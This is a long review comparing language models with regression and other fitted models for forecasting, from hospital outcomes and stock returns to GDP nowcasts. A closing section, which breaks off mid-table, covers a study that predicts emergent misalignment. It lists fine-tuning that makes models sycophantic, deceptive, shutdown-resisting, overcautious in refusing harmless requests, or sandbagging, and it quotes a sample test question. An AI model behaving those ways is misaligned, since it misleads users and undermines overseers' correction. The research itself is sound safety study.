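Hospital records contain far more cases, and their outcomes are much harder to forecast. The table compares the AUROC of fitted models and language models in three studies. CatBoost is a tree method like XGBoost, while AdaCare and the LSTM are neural networks that process a patient's measurements over time.

| Outcome | Fitted model | AUROC | Language model | AUROC |
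|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge within 24 hours, Vanderbilt | CatBoost | 0.847 | GPT-4, five solved cases | 0.638 |
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, Boston | CatBoost | 0.894 | GPT-4, five solved cases | 0.610 |
| Death in hospital, Boston | AdaCare | 0.943 | GPT-4o, examples in prompt | 0.860 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Boston | LSTM | 0.825 | GPT-5 | 0.657 |
| Return to emergency and admission, Weill Cornell | CatBoost | 0.723 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, also reading notes | 0.746 |
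| Return to emergency and admission, Vanderbilt | Logistic regression | 0.799 | GPT-5 mini, also reading notes | 0.789 |

The first two rows come from *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models now, on 1,500 cases from each hospital. For the discharge forecast, 15 of the cues came from the log of how staff used the patient's electronic record. General medical knowledge is little help in interpreting such a log, but a fitted model can learn what it means from past patients. The researchers had also used CatBoost to choose those 15 cues, which probably helped CatBoost a little.

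In predicting transfers to intensive care, GPT-4 ranked patients better than GPT-3.5 but was less well calibrated. GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.602 and a Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better). GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random, with an AUROC of 0.517, but its Brier score was 0.060, probably because few patients go to intensive care and it gave nearly every patient a low probability. CatBoost's Brier score was 0.042. In predicting discharges, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.251, no better than answering 50% for every patient.

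Giving GPT-4 five solved cases from similar patients hardly changed its ranking on either task, but it improved the model's Brier score on the intensive care task from 0.219 to 0.152. Four solved cases had similarly improved Gemini's Brier score at Huangshan.

Newer language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and several from DeepSeek, against 11 fitted models on records from the Boston hospital and from COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. Fully trained models generally did best on tables. The comparison includes no logistic regression, so it can't show whether a simple formula would still have beaten the language models. Predicting death was also easier than it sounds, because every model received measurements from the whole hospital stay, up to discharge or death. GPT-5 was much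 further behind on readmission, which is a real forecast because it happens after discharge.

GPT-5 did better with text, forecasting readmission with an AUROC of 0.863 from doctors' discharge summaries alone. Adding the table lowered this to 0.738. A regression trained on 8,750 patients, by contrast, can learn to give a useless input a weight near zero. Clinicians who read the explanations for 60 of the language models' false alarms found wrong or invented facts in 28% of them.

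Other studies of tables are no more encouraging for language models. *XAI4LLM* (2024) tried seventy prompt designs for predicting heart disease and diabetes, but conventional models still balanced missed cases and false alarms better. In *EHRStruct* (2025), GPT-4.1 had the highest AUROC of any general language model on the tasks that required medical knowledge, at 0.633.

#### When the language model also reads the notes

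The last two rows of the table compare forecasts made from different inputs. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise each emergency patient's notes and record, then forecast whether the patient would return within nine days and need admission. The fitted models in the table used only the coded record.

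At Weill Cornell in New York, with 100,000 visits, the language model in the best of its several setups led CatBoost by 0.023, which was barely significant. At Vanderbilt, logistic regression was slightly ahead, but only 106 of the 10,000 patients returned and were admitted. The margin of error runs from a large lead for the regression to a moderate one for the language model, so the result does little to show which is better.

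Liu and colleagues also gave CatBoost the notes as long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This lowered CatBoost's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.666 at Weill Cornell and raised it from 0.720 to 0.765 at Vanderbilt. The lists add hundreds of columns with no obvious meaning, which are a poor substitute for a few well-chosen cues. The researchers did not code the notes into facts such as "lives alone" or "left against advice" and give those to the regression, so Gemini's lead at Weill Cornell may come entirely from the extra information in the notes.

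About 24% of its summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support. The summaries also took a lot of computation to produce. The best setup processed about 17,600 tokens, or word fragments, for each patient, while the regression needed about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

### Company accounts and economic growth

In finance, the best-known result in favour of language models comes from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 Turbo companies' balance sheets and income statements without names or dates and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. When told to work through trends and ratios as an analyst would, the model was right about 60% of the time. Human analysts and a logistic regression on financial ratios were each right about 53% of the time. Without those instructions,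 the language model did no better than the analysts or the regression.

A neural network trained on the same ratios as the regression also reached about 60%, so outside knowledge isn't needed to explain the language model's lead over the regression. Removing names and dates lowers the risk that the language model recalls a company's later earnings instead of predicting them, although a distinctive set of figures could still identify a large firm.

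Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2024), in *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, made a stricter comparison with only five cues. All three worked for State Street, a financial company that sells research to investors. They classed US interest rates, inflation, government spending, share returns and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as low, medium or high for each quarter from 1980 to early 2024. The outcome was whether the economy grew in the same quarter, so the test measures inference about the present rather than forecasting.

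Mistral 7b, a small open model, received the five words with no date or country. It was right in 72% of quarters, compared with 68% for a logistic regression and 67% for a random forest. Its four-point lead over the logistic regression amounts to about seven of the 172 quarters in which Mistral gave a clear answer.

Always answering "positive" would have beaten all three, with 88% accuracy, because growth was negative in only 21 of the 176 quarters. Mistral answered "negative" in roughly 50 quarters. To make the comparison even, Czasonis and colleagues set the regression's cutoff so that it answered "negative" equally often. This forced the regression to make many false alarms, so its 68% accuracy is not what it would have reached with a cutoff chosen to avoid errors.

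Mistral's predictions did contain some signal. The economy shrank in nearly 25% of the quarters the model classified as negative, compared with about 7% of those it classified as positive. The regression's gap was less than half as large and not statistically significant. But Czasonis and colleagues did not test the difference between the two gaps, and the data included only 21 quarters of decline.

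Mistral also learned from later material than the regression did. For a quarter in 1980, the regression could learn only from data for 1955 to early 1980, while Mistral's training text included four more decades of writing about inflation, recessions and share prices. Hiding the date stops the model from recalling the answer for a quarter, but it doesn't remove the influence of what economists later learned from that quarter.

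### Social outcomes and the effect of instruction tuning

Cruz and colleagues tested language models on US census records, using outcomes such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The larger models ranked people well by how likely the outcome was, even without seeing any examples with known outcomes. But their probabilities were badly calibrated, and the direction of the error depended on how the model had been trained.

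Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, then usually train it further to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning. The models that Cruz and colleagues tested gave probabilities too close to 50% before instruction tuning, but afterwards the probabilities on the answer letters were too extreme. Instruction tuning teaches a model to commit to an answer, so a model that favours "yes" may put nearly all its probability on "yes" even when the outcome is uncertain.

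Suppose 70% of the people with a given profile earn more than $50,000. Answering 0.7 for each of them gives an average Brier score of 0.21. A model that answers 0.98 gets 0.7 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.98², or about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. If the model's answers for other profiles are too extreme in the same way, it can still rank the profiles in the correct order.

In Bigan and Dufour's medical test, both language models were instruction-tuned, and almost all the probabilities read from their answers were close to 0 or 1, so their Brier scores were very poor. Fitting a correction curve to the same few labelled patients brought these scores level with those of the best of the fitted models. The fitted models did not get such a correction, although several used the kind of setting that distorted the regression's probabilities at Huangshan.

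On both Ren and colleagues' tables and the Huangshan questionnaires, language models ranked cases well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A researcher who has collected local outcomes to correct those probabilities could also use the outcomes to fit a regression.

### How many solved cases a regression needs

A regression improves as the number of solved cases grows, while a zero-shot language model's accuracy stays the same. The regression therefore overtakes the language model at some point, unless the language model has relevant information that the cues leave out. The arithmetic of weights gives a rough idea of how many cases this takes.

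Let R be the accuracy of the best weighted sum of k cues, measured as a correlation, and r the accuracy of the language model. Fitting the weights to n cases adds random error to the regression's forecasts, with a variance of about k(1 − R²)/n. The regression's accuracy on new cases is then

R² / √(R² + k(1 − R²)/n)

Setting this equal to r and solving for n gives the crossover:

n = k(1 − R²) / (R² × (R²/r² − 1))

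The table uses R = 0.6.

| Accuracy of the language model | Solved cases needed with 8 cues | With 20 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 81 |
| 0.55 | 75 | 187 |
| 0.58 | 203 | 507 |

A small improvement in the language model moves the crossover a long way, because each extra case helps a regression less as it approaches the best weights. More cues also delay the crossover. These figures are only a guide, since ordinary regression does worse than they suggest when cases barely outnumber cues, while modern versions that pull uncertain weights towards zero do better.

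#### Measured crossovers

Bigan and Dufour designed their study to find this point. They used 20 cues to predict death within 30 days in 1,205 patients with sepsis, 8 cues to predict spread of the cancer to the lymph nodes in 462 patients with stomach cancer, and 10 cues to predict which of two types of leukaemia 584 patients had. The data appeared online after the stated training cutoffs of the two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so leakage is unlikely.

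The prompts for GPT-4o and Llama included 10, 20 or 50 example patients with the correct answers. The same examples were used to train logistic regression, two methods based on decision trees, and two neural networks designed for tabular data. Each number of examples had nine different training sets and a test set of 400 patients.

Given ten patients with known outcomes, both language models ranked new patients significantly better than every fitted model on all three outcomes. The language models' AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. With 20 patients, they were still significantly ahead on sepsis and stomach cancer. The fitted models needed about 50 patients to match what the language models achieved with ten. The lead had faded by 50 patients, where the study stopped, so it doesn't show how many the fitted models would need to pull ahead. Bigan and Dufour own shares in TinyPred, a company that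 develops prediction models, so they have a financial interest in the result.

Sixteen per cent of the sepsis patients died, so a training set of ten contained one or two deaths, too few for any method to learn 20 weights. The language models' forecasts also varied much less from one training set to another, which suggests that they relied mainly on information about sepsis from the models' earlier training. Testing the models with no solved cases would have shown this directly, but the study did not do this. It also did not compare them with an equal-weight sum of the cues, which would have been harder to beat than a regression fitted to ten patients.

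In the study's most informative experiment, Bigan and Dufour removed the context by replacing each cue's name with a code such as C0 or C1, putting all the values on a common scale, and changing "dies" and "survives" to 1 and 0. The statistical patterns in the solved cases stayed the same, but the language models' lead disappeared. So on these tables, the language models' advantage came from knowing what the cues mean, and there is no sign that they combine unfamiliar numbers better than a formula does.

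Smaller changes to the prompt support this. Leaving out the units made no difference. Moving each cue's name to the next cue, so that one blood test appeared under another's name, lowered accuracy on sepsis and leukaemia but hardly changed it on stomach cancer. Many of the stomach cancer cues were words or codes such as "T1a", a tumour stage, which a language model can recognise under any heading.

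In other studies the crossover varies widely with the difficulty of the outcome.

| Outcome | With few solved cases | With more |
|---|---|---|
| Death from COVID-19, Tongji Hospital | CatBoost already at 0.994 with 10 | No room for improvement |
| Death in hospital, Boston | Best language model 0.860, best fitted model 0.800 with 10 | Best fitted model 0.943 with 8,750 |
| Sepsis deaths and spread of stomach cancer | Language models ahead with 10 and 20 | Lead fades at about 50 |
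| Type of leukaemia | Language models ahead with 10 | Lead no longer consistent at 20 |

The COVID-19 row shows that a fitted model needs very few cases when the cues predict the outcome almost perfectly. The Boston row is weaker evidence for language models than it looks. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.86 is about 0.06, as large as the lead. GPT-4o also reached 0.860 only with Zhu and colleagues' most elaborate prompt, which included examples. With the same instructions but no examples, it reached 0.762, below the fitted model with ten cases.

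Grushina and colleagues' estimate is in the same range: on their simpler tables, a zero-shot language model did about as well as a model fitted to about 16 solved cases. Together, these results put the crossover between fewer than ten and several dozen cases on most of the tables tested. Most of the language models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and a better model would raise the crossover. But with hundreds of patients or more, which most hospitals can collect for a common condition, the fitted models clearly outperformed the language models in nearly every large comparison on the same columns.

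### Language models that choose cues or suggest weights

If a language model's advantage comes from what it has learned about the meaning of the cues, a researcher can use the model to choose the cues and a regression to combine them into a forecast. Dawes and Corrigan recommended much the same division of labour between human experts and formulas.

In *LLM-Select* (2024), Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar gave a language model only the names of the cues and a description of the outcome, with no data, and asked how important each cue was. Forecasts using the cues GPT-4 chose were about as accurate as forecasts using cues that standard statistical methods picked from the data. One practical use is deciding which cues to collect before there is any data. The main doubt is about well-known public tables, because the model's training data may have included articles about which of their columns predict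 best.

*LLM-Lasso* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the final choice to the data. The lasso is a regression that charges a price for every weight, so that weak cues drop out. It looks for the weights b that minimise

squared error + λ × (p₁|b₁| + p₂|b₂| + …)

In the ordinary lasso, the penalty factor p is 1 for every cue. In LLM-Lasso, the language model sets the penalties and gives low ones to cues it rates as relevant. A cue with a low penalty needs little evidence to stay in the formula, while one with a high penalty needs strong evidence. The method also uses solved cases to check how far to rely on the suggested penalties, which limits the damage when the language model is wrong. This matters most in genetics, where a table may have thousands of columns and only a hundred patients.

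A language model can also suggest the weights themselves. In *AutoElicit* (2024), Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi asked a language model for a best guess of each weight in a linear model and for how uncertain the guess was. They repeated the request in many wordings and pooled the answers. A regression started from the pooled guesses and revised them as labelled cases came in. In a test on detecting urinary infections in people with dementia, they estimated that this saved more than six months of collecting labelled cases. The method also did better than a language model forecasting with the labelled cases in its prompt.

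The value of such a guess depends on its typical error. With unrelated cues, a guess that is typically wrong by t is about as accurate as a weight fitted to

(1 − R²) / t²

solved cases. With R = 0.6, a typical error of 0.1 makes the guess worth 64 cases, and an error of 0.2 makes it worth 16. The best estimate averages the guess and the fitted weight in proportion to the number of cases behind each. With 60 real cases and a guess worth 64, the guess gets about half the say. With 1,000 real cases it gets 6%, so a regression that starts from the language model's weights keeps most of the early advantage and loses little later, provided that the stated uncertainty is honest. An overconfident language model would hold the weights near its own guesses for too long.

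With this arrangement, the researcher queries the language model once per table rather than once per patient, so no patient's record has to leave the hospital. The result is a fixed formula whose weights a doctor can read. However, the formula lacks the language model's ability to notice a "broken leg", an unusual fact about an individual case that should override the formula's prediction.

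## Experiments on time series: language models against extrapolation

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity over time, such as monthly inflation or a shop's daily sales. The cues for forecasting a value are the values before it, so each past value and the values before it form a solved case. A language model given the whole series therefore receives the solved cases a formula learns from.

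### The statistical forecasts

Suppose a clinic had 100, 110 and 130 patients in the last three months. The persistence forecast for next month is 130. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and updates it with each new value:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100, the level rises to 105 and then to 117.5, which is the forecast. Each value counts half as much as the one after it. Setting α to 1 gives the persistence forecast. A smaller α suits a noisy series, where the last value is partly due to chance.

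An autoregression predicts a series from its own past with weights fitted to the data. The simplest version is

next value = c + φ × latest value

If c is 50 and φ is 0.5, the forecast after a value of 130 is 115, halfway back to the long-run average of 100. If φ is negative, the model forecasts a value below the average after one above it. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models extend this by forecasting changes instead of levels when a series drifts, and by correcting for their own recent errors.

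Experiments also compare language models with neural networks trained on very large collections of time series, such as electricity use, traffic and sales. Amazon's Chronos is one example. Like a zero-shot language model, such a network can forecast a series it was never fitted to, but it is trained on numbers instead of text.

Xu and colleagues describe ARIMA as a strong baseline that takes little computation. In the M4 forecasting competition, combinations of methods and hybrids did well, and the leading entries in its successor, M5, relied heavily on decision trees trained on many series at once. A language model that beats persistence, which repeats the last observed value, should therefore also be compared with these stronger methods.

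### Numbers as text

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and a number such as 1304.5 may be split at awkward places. In 2023 Nate Gruver and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. They rescaled the series, gave every value the same number of digits, put spaces between the digits for models that needed them, and separated the values with commas. The language model then continued the string as it would continue a sentence. They repeated this many times to get a range of possible futures and used the median as the forecast. They claimed that language models could extrapolate this way about as well as models built for forecasting, without any training on the task.

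Other researchers built the language model into a larger forecasting system, which they trained on numbers. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested three such systems in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* These systems convert a series into lists of numbers in the language model's internal format, pass them through the model's layers, and use a final layer to turn the result into a forecast.

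Tan and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one version they deleted the language model, so the converted series went almost directly to the final layer. In a second they replaced it with a single attention layer, which lets each part of the series affect how the system processes the others. In a third they replaced it with one transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. They trained each version on the same data as the original system and compared its errors on later values with the original's.

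According to Xu and colleagues' summary, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The forecasts had come from the parts around the language model. The ablation doesn't test Gruver's method, which has no such parts, and the series in the ablation have no informative text.

Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models. Language models also need far more computation. Many newer systems instead have the language model call a statistical program and use its forecast.

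### The weights behind a stock forecast

The lens model can show where a language model's extrapolation goes wrong. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do the following week. GPT-4o ranked the stocks in nearly 1,300 of these contests, using a grid of their returns over the previous 12 weeks without names or dates.

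The researchers then fitted the same regression three times, with the 12 past returns as the cues:

score = b₀ + b₁ × last week's return + b₂ × the return two weeks ago + … + b₁₂ × the return 12 weeks ago

The score was the average ranking people gave a stock in the first regression, GPT-4o's ranking in the second, and the stock's actual return the following week in the third. The first two regressions show how people and GPT-4o weighted past returns, and the third shows which weights would have predicted the actual return.

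| | Direction of the weights | Last week's weight compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| People | All positive | About 3 times as large |
| GPT-4o | Positive for recent weeks | More than 10 times as large |
| Actual returns | Many negative, three of them significantly | – |

Both people and GPT-4o expected recent winners to keep winning, but those winners tended to fall back. GPT-4o relied on the latest week even more than people did. When Chen and colleagues replaced the returns with ranks within each contest, a weighted sum of past ranks explained 82% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. In lens model terms, its consistency was about 0.9, but its weights mostly had the wrong sign.

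Judgmental bootstrapping would have made these forecasts worse, because it removes a judge's noise but keeps the weights, and here the weights had the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues split GPT-4o's forecasts into the part that past returns explain and the remainder. The explained part had the more reliable negative relationship with later returns.

A formula that ranked last week's losers first would probably have done better than GPT-4o. The study did not include one, and the weights that would have worked were estimated from the same contests, so they may partly fit chance patterns. However, economists have documented short-term reversals in share prices since 1990, so a forecaster could have chosen in advance to give recent returns a negative weight. GPT-4o had presumably processed some of that literature during training, but it still extrapolated from recent returns.

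Memory of actual outcomes can't explain the pattern. In new contests from March to November 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, the weight on the latest return was 25.6, compared with 23.3 in contests before the cutoff. GPT-4o also extrapolated from price charts, and from simulated market returns that Chen and colleagues designed to reverse. Asking it to reason step by step or to avoid behavioural biases did not remove the tendency. The most effective prompt, which included a summary of a well-known paper on extrapolation by investors, reduced the effect by about 40%.

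In a second experiment, GPT-4o received up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and gave an expected return for the next month, with a range meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. Across 10,000 cases, its expected return averaged 2.2%. Repeating each stock's past average would have given 1.4%, much closer to the actual average of 1.15%. GPT-4o's ranges contained 76.9% of the outcomes, while ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns contained 79.0%. Company executives in earlier surveys did much worse than either.

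These results come from models released in 2024. Claude and o1, an early reasoning model, extrapolated similarly when forecasting the whole market, but newer models may weigh past returns differently.

### When text adds information

A language model can also use information that isn't in the series. If a clinic announces that it will close for two weeks in August, a forecaster can't predict the drop from past patient numbers alone. In *Context is Key*, Andrew Williams and colleagues collected forecasting tasks in which the numbers come with such text. They tested language models with and without the text, alongside statistical models and pretrained time-series models that could use only the numbers. The best language models beat the numerical models when they had the text but did much worse without it.

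Running the language model with and without the text separates the value of the text from skill at extrapolation. Suppose a statistical model has an average error of 10, and a language model has an error of 12 with the numbers alone and 7 with the text added. The language model's lead of 3 is a gain of 5 from the text minus a loss of 2 from worse extrapolation. A researcher who codes the closure as an extra column might reduce the statistical model's error to 6, below the language model's 7. Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which the text matters, so their results show that language models can use such information, but not how often it is available in practice.

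There are examples of both effects in research on finance and economics. *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth* (André, Bessec and Goulby, 2025) describes a study by Xie and colleagues in which ChatGPT predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. Adding tweets to the past prices improved its forecasts, but it still did worse than a linear regression on features of the prices. The paper also reviews a study in which de Bondt and Sun had ChatGPT score the written comments published with a business survey and put the score into a regression. This improved estimates of euro-area growth on average, but not in 2023 and 2024.

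### French growth with and without the pandemic

André and colleagues ran their own test on nowcasts, which estimate economic growth in a quarter before the official figure appears. They compared three language models with an autoregression and two models that the Banque de France, the French central bank, uses for nowcasting. One, MIBA, is a regression on a few answers from the bank's survey of manufacturers. The other, MF3PRF, condenses 60 monthly series into a few combined indicators.

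The two sides had different inputs. The language models received a date, a request for the growth rate and an instruction to ignore any later information, but no data. Any information they had about the French economy came from their training text.

The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points of growth, of forecasts made just after each quarter ended, from 2010 to 2023. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count much more than small ones.

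| Forecaster | Without 2020 and 2021 | With 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.308 | 3.412 |
| MIBA | 0.170 | 2.892 |
| MF3PRF | 0.170 | 3.021 |
| GPT-4o | 0.189 | 0.523 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.200 | 0.925 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.205 | 3.668 |

In normal quarters, all three language models beat the autoregression but lost to the central bank's models. The autoregression is too weak a baseline here, because a regression with a few survey answers was nearly twice as accurate.

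Including the pandemic reverses the order for GPT-4o and Gemini but not for Claude, which did worse than the autoregression. Eight quarters account for more than 99% of MIBA's total squared error, so the second column barely measures accuracy in the other 48.

A lockdown is a broken-leg cue, and MIBA has no input variable for it. A person who knew that the government had closed most shops would also have overridden the formula. According to André and colleagues, the bank stopped relying on its usual models during the pandemic and used a dashboard of fast-moving data on individual industries. That dashboard would have been a fairer comparison for a crisis, but the study does not include it.

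GPT-4o and Gemini may also have memorized the collapse of 2020 from their training text. To check, André and colleagues counted words in the explanations that came with the forecasts. Words about the pandemic became common only from February 2020, as in the French press. In normal quarters, the language models' estimates were also closer to the first official growth figures than to the later revised ones. The researchers take this as further evidence against memorization. This second argument is weak because newspapers report the first figure most widely, so a model that had memorized the news would probably reproduce that figure.

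The language of the request also affected accuracy. All three models generally did no better in French than in English, and Claude's error in normal quarters was about 3.6 to 6 times as large in French. MIBA doesn't have this problem because its inputs are numbers.

### Simulated professional forecasters

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys about 40 professional forecasters every quarter. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini imitate the panel's members. Each prompt described one forecaster's job and education and supplied economic data available at the time, along with the panel's past median forecasts. The researchers compared the median simulated answer with the median real one from 1999 to 2023.

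The simulated panel was more accurate than the real panel on most measures beyond the current quarter, though often only slightly. Its average error for unemployment a year ahead was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the real panel. The real panel was more accurate for the number of people in work a year ahead.

The study does not compare GPT-4o mini with a formula. Many members of the real panel use statistical models and adjust the results, so their median already combines formulas and judgment. GPT-4o mini also received earlier medians, so the obvious baseline is a rule that repeats the last median or updates it with the newest data. Without such a rule, the study can't show whether the language model improved on a forecast it had been given or mostly copied it. Market questions on ForecastBench have the same problem.

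Hansen and colleagues tried to measure how much each input mattered. In their detailed results, removing all the inputs from the prompt raised the error for real GDP, the size of the economy after inflation, by 53% to 657%. They attribute the increase to leaving out the past medians and give the upper figure as 757%, but the error was 7.57 times the original, which is a rise of 657%.

The table gives errors for the current quarter as multiples of the error with the full prompt. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked the model to recall the actual figure instead of forecasting it.

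| Quantity | Past medians but no current data | Neither | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 1.37 | 7.57 | 38.04 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.74 | 1.07 | 0.91 |

For real GDP, removing both the current data and the medians made the error about 5.5 times as large as removing the current data alone. The study did not remove only the medians, so they may matter less when the model also has recent figures.

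For the other two rows, unemployment and the Treasury bill rate, the results don't rule out that GPT-4o mini remembered the values instead of forecasting them. With no data at all, it estimated both almost as accurately as with the full prompt, and when asked to recall them it missed by only about a third of a percentage point. Hansen and colleagues regard the model's poor recall of real GDP as evidence that it was forecasting and not remembering, but real GDP is a poor test of memory because it is a large dollar figure that statisticians later restate.

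A test on 2024, after the model's training data ended, gave mixed results. The real panel's median was often more accurate, including for unemployment in the current quarter, where its error was 0.07 and the simulated panel's was 0.13. Four quarters are too few to establish which panel is more accurate. The simulated panel's error was also 0.00 for several components of GDP in the current quarter, which is not believable for a real forecast and suggests that the actual values had entered the prompt.

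### Fake dates

Both of these studies told language models to ignore later information. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examined whether such an instruction works. They gave models the latest US interest, growth and inflation rates and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead.

Their first test uses two prompts with identical economic figures. One gives the real date, for example 15 May 2005, and the other sets the same situation in February 2030. Both tell the model to use no information from after May 2002 except the figures in the prompt. If the model follows this instruction, the date should make no difference, because both dates fall after the cutoff. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably using information from its training data about 2005 and the years after it.

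The researchers repeated this for 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt, and tested whether the two sets of forecasts differed by no more than chance would explain. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading open models at the time, all failed this test for all three quantities. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic.

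In November 2008, for example, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts, whereas they emphasised inflation more when given the fake date. The figures for May 2021 also combined weak growth with high inflation, but all three models identified a recovery from the pandemic when given the real date and forecast faster growth.

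The second test moves the limit on the model's knowledge up to the forecast date, so a difference between the real and the fake date can now also come from legitimate background knowledge, such as what central bankers had said that month. Such a difference still matters for a backtest, because a language model has rich background knowledge about 2008 but may have no information about recent months when it is used to forecast next year, unless it can search. Its accuracy on the past would then overstate its accuracy in use. All three models failed this test too.

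Failing the tests suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. A model may react to the date for reasons unrelated to leakage, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month even when all the dates were in the future. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts for different dates up to 2035, and in most cases the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. A model may also misunderstand an instruction that separates today's date from the limit on its knowledge. Passing doesn't rule out leakage either, because the same later information could influence both forecasts.

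The models' explanations did not reliably show what information they had used. DeepSeek often justified a gloomy forecast for 2008 by citing only the three figures, without mentioning the crisis, but it reached a different conclusion when the same figures had a fake date. Counting words in explanations, as André and colleagues did, can therefore miss leakage.

A fitted autoregression passes both tests automatically because its forecast depends only on the numbers. For an equally clean comparison, researchers must record a language model's forecasts before the outcomes are known, and economic growth has only four outcomes a year. Matching the 48 normal quarters in the French study would take 12 years. Researchers can collect enough outcomes much sooner by forecasting many series at once, as Chen and colleagues did with 22 simulated stock contests a week.

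## Predicting how AI models will behave

A researcher can quickly score forecasts of another AI model's behaviour, because training the model and questioning it doesn't require waiting for elections or quarterly figures. If the experiment is new, its result cannot be in any forecaster's training text. Such forecasts would also help developers, who usually learn how a training run has changed a model only by testing it afterwards.

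In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models and a logistic regression predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on data with one narrow flaw makes it misbehave in many other ways. For example, a model that learns to flatter users about their business plans may also become more deceptive. Each forecast gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common.

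### What counts as an event

The study covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, resisting shutdown and refusing harmless requests. Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of misbehaviour in one field, such as coding help from an assistant that plays down its abilities and gives shallow solutions. Six contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 are samples of ordinary training data in which 0% to 50% of the rows are flawed.

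The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four answers, one of which shows the failure. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and newer language models removed the unclear or unrealistic ones. In one sycophancy question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer calls this an excellent strategy. Every model answered each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A model's score is the share of its answers that are misaligned.

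A rise in this share counts as an event if it passes two tests. First, it must be statistically significant across the 200 questions. Second, it must exceed a threshold that allows for the drift that any fine-tuning causes:

threshold = μ + K × σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the change in the same model after fine-tuning on the six factual datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that no more than 5% of harmless runs would pass. For example, if harmless data raise a model's share of sycophantic answers by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3, the share must rise by more than 1.1 points to pass.

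Outside the factual datasets, 15% of the events are rises of less than one percentage point, which few users would notice. Leaving these out hardly changed the results.

The regression's training set had 2,336 cases from 12 models and 20 datasets. Each case combined one model, one dataset and one failure. The test set used nine other datasets and the five most capable models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so both the model and the data were new in every test case. None of the five is among today's leading models.

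Of the 426 test cases, 95 (22%) were events. The cases came from 27 fine-tuning runs, with each run giving one case for every failure the researchers could measure. A dataset that corrupts a model broadly turns many of that run's cases into events, so the test provides less evidence than 426 independent cases would.

### Four signals and a formula

The regression uses four cues, which Chen and colleagues call signals. The weights in the table apply to signals measured in standard deviations from their training average.

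| Signal | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the failure | Share of training cases in which this failure became more common | 0.96 |
| Push towards this failure | Score from 0 to 100 that a language model gives after studying the dataset | −0.50 |
| Broad push towards misbehaviour | The dataset's highest such score for any of the 16 failures | 2.40 |
| Starting rate | Share of misaligned answers that the target model gives before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

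Two language models produce the scores for the dataset. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows, searches them for suspicious patterns and writes a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, some of the rows and a definition of the failure, and scores how coherently the data push a model towards that failure. The researchers average five such scores.

The intercept is −1.97, so a case that is average on every signal gets a probability of 12%. The probability rises to 48% if both dataset scores are one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation higher.

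The two dataset scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate their effects, and only their combined weight of 1.90 matters. The negative weight on the second signal therefore does not mean that data aimed at a failure make that failure less likely. Dropping the second signal left the accuracy unchanged.

### Good ranking, poor probabilities

The skill scores below use a constant forecast of 22% as the reference. Inkling is an open model from the company Thinking Machines.

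| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
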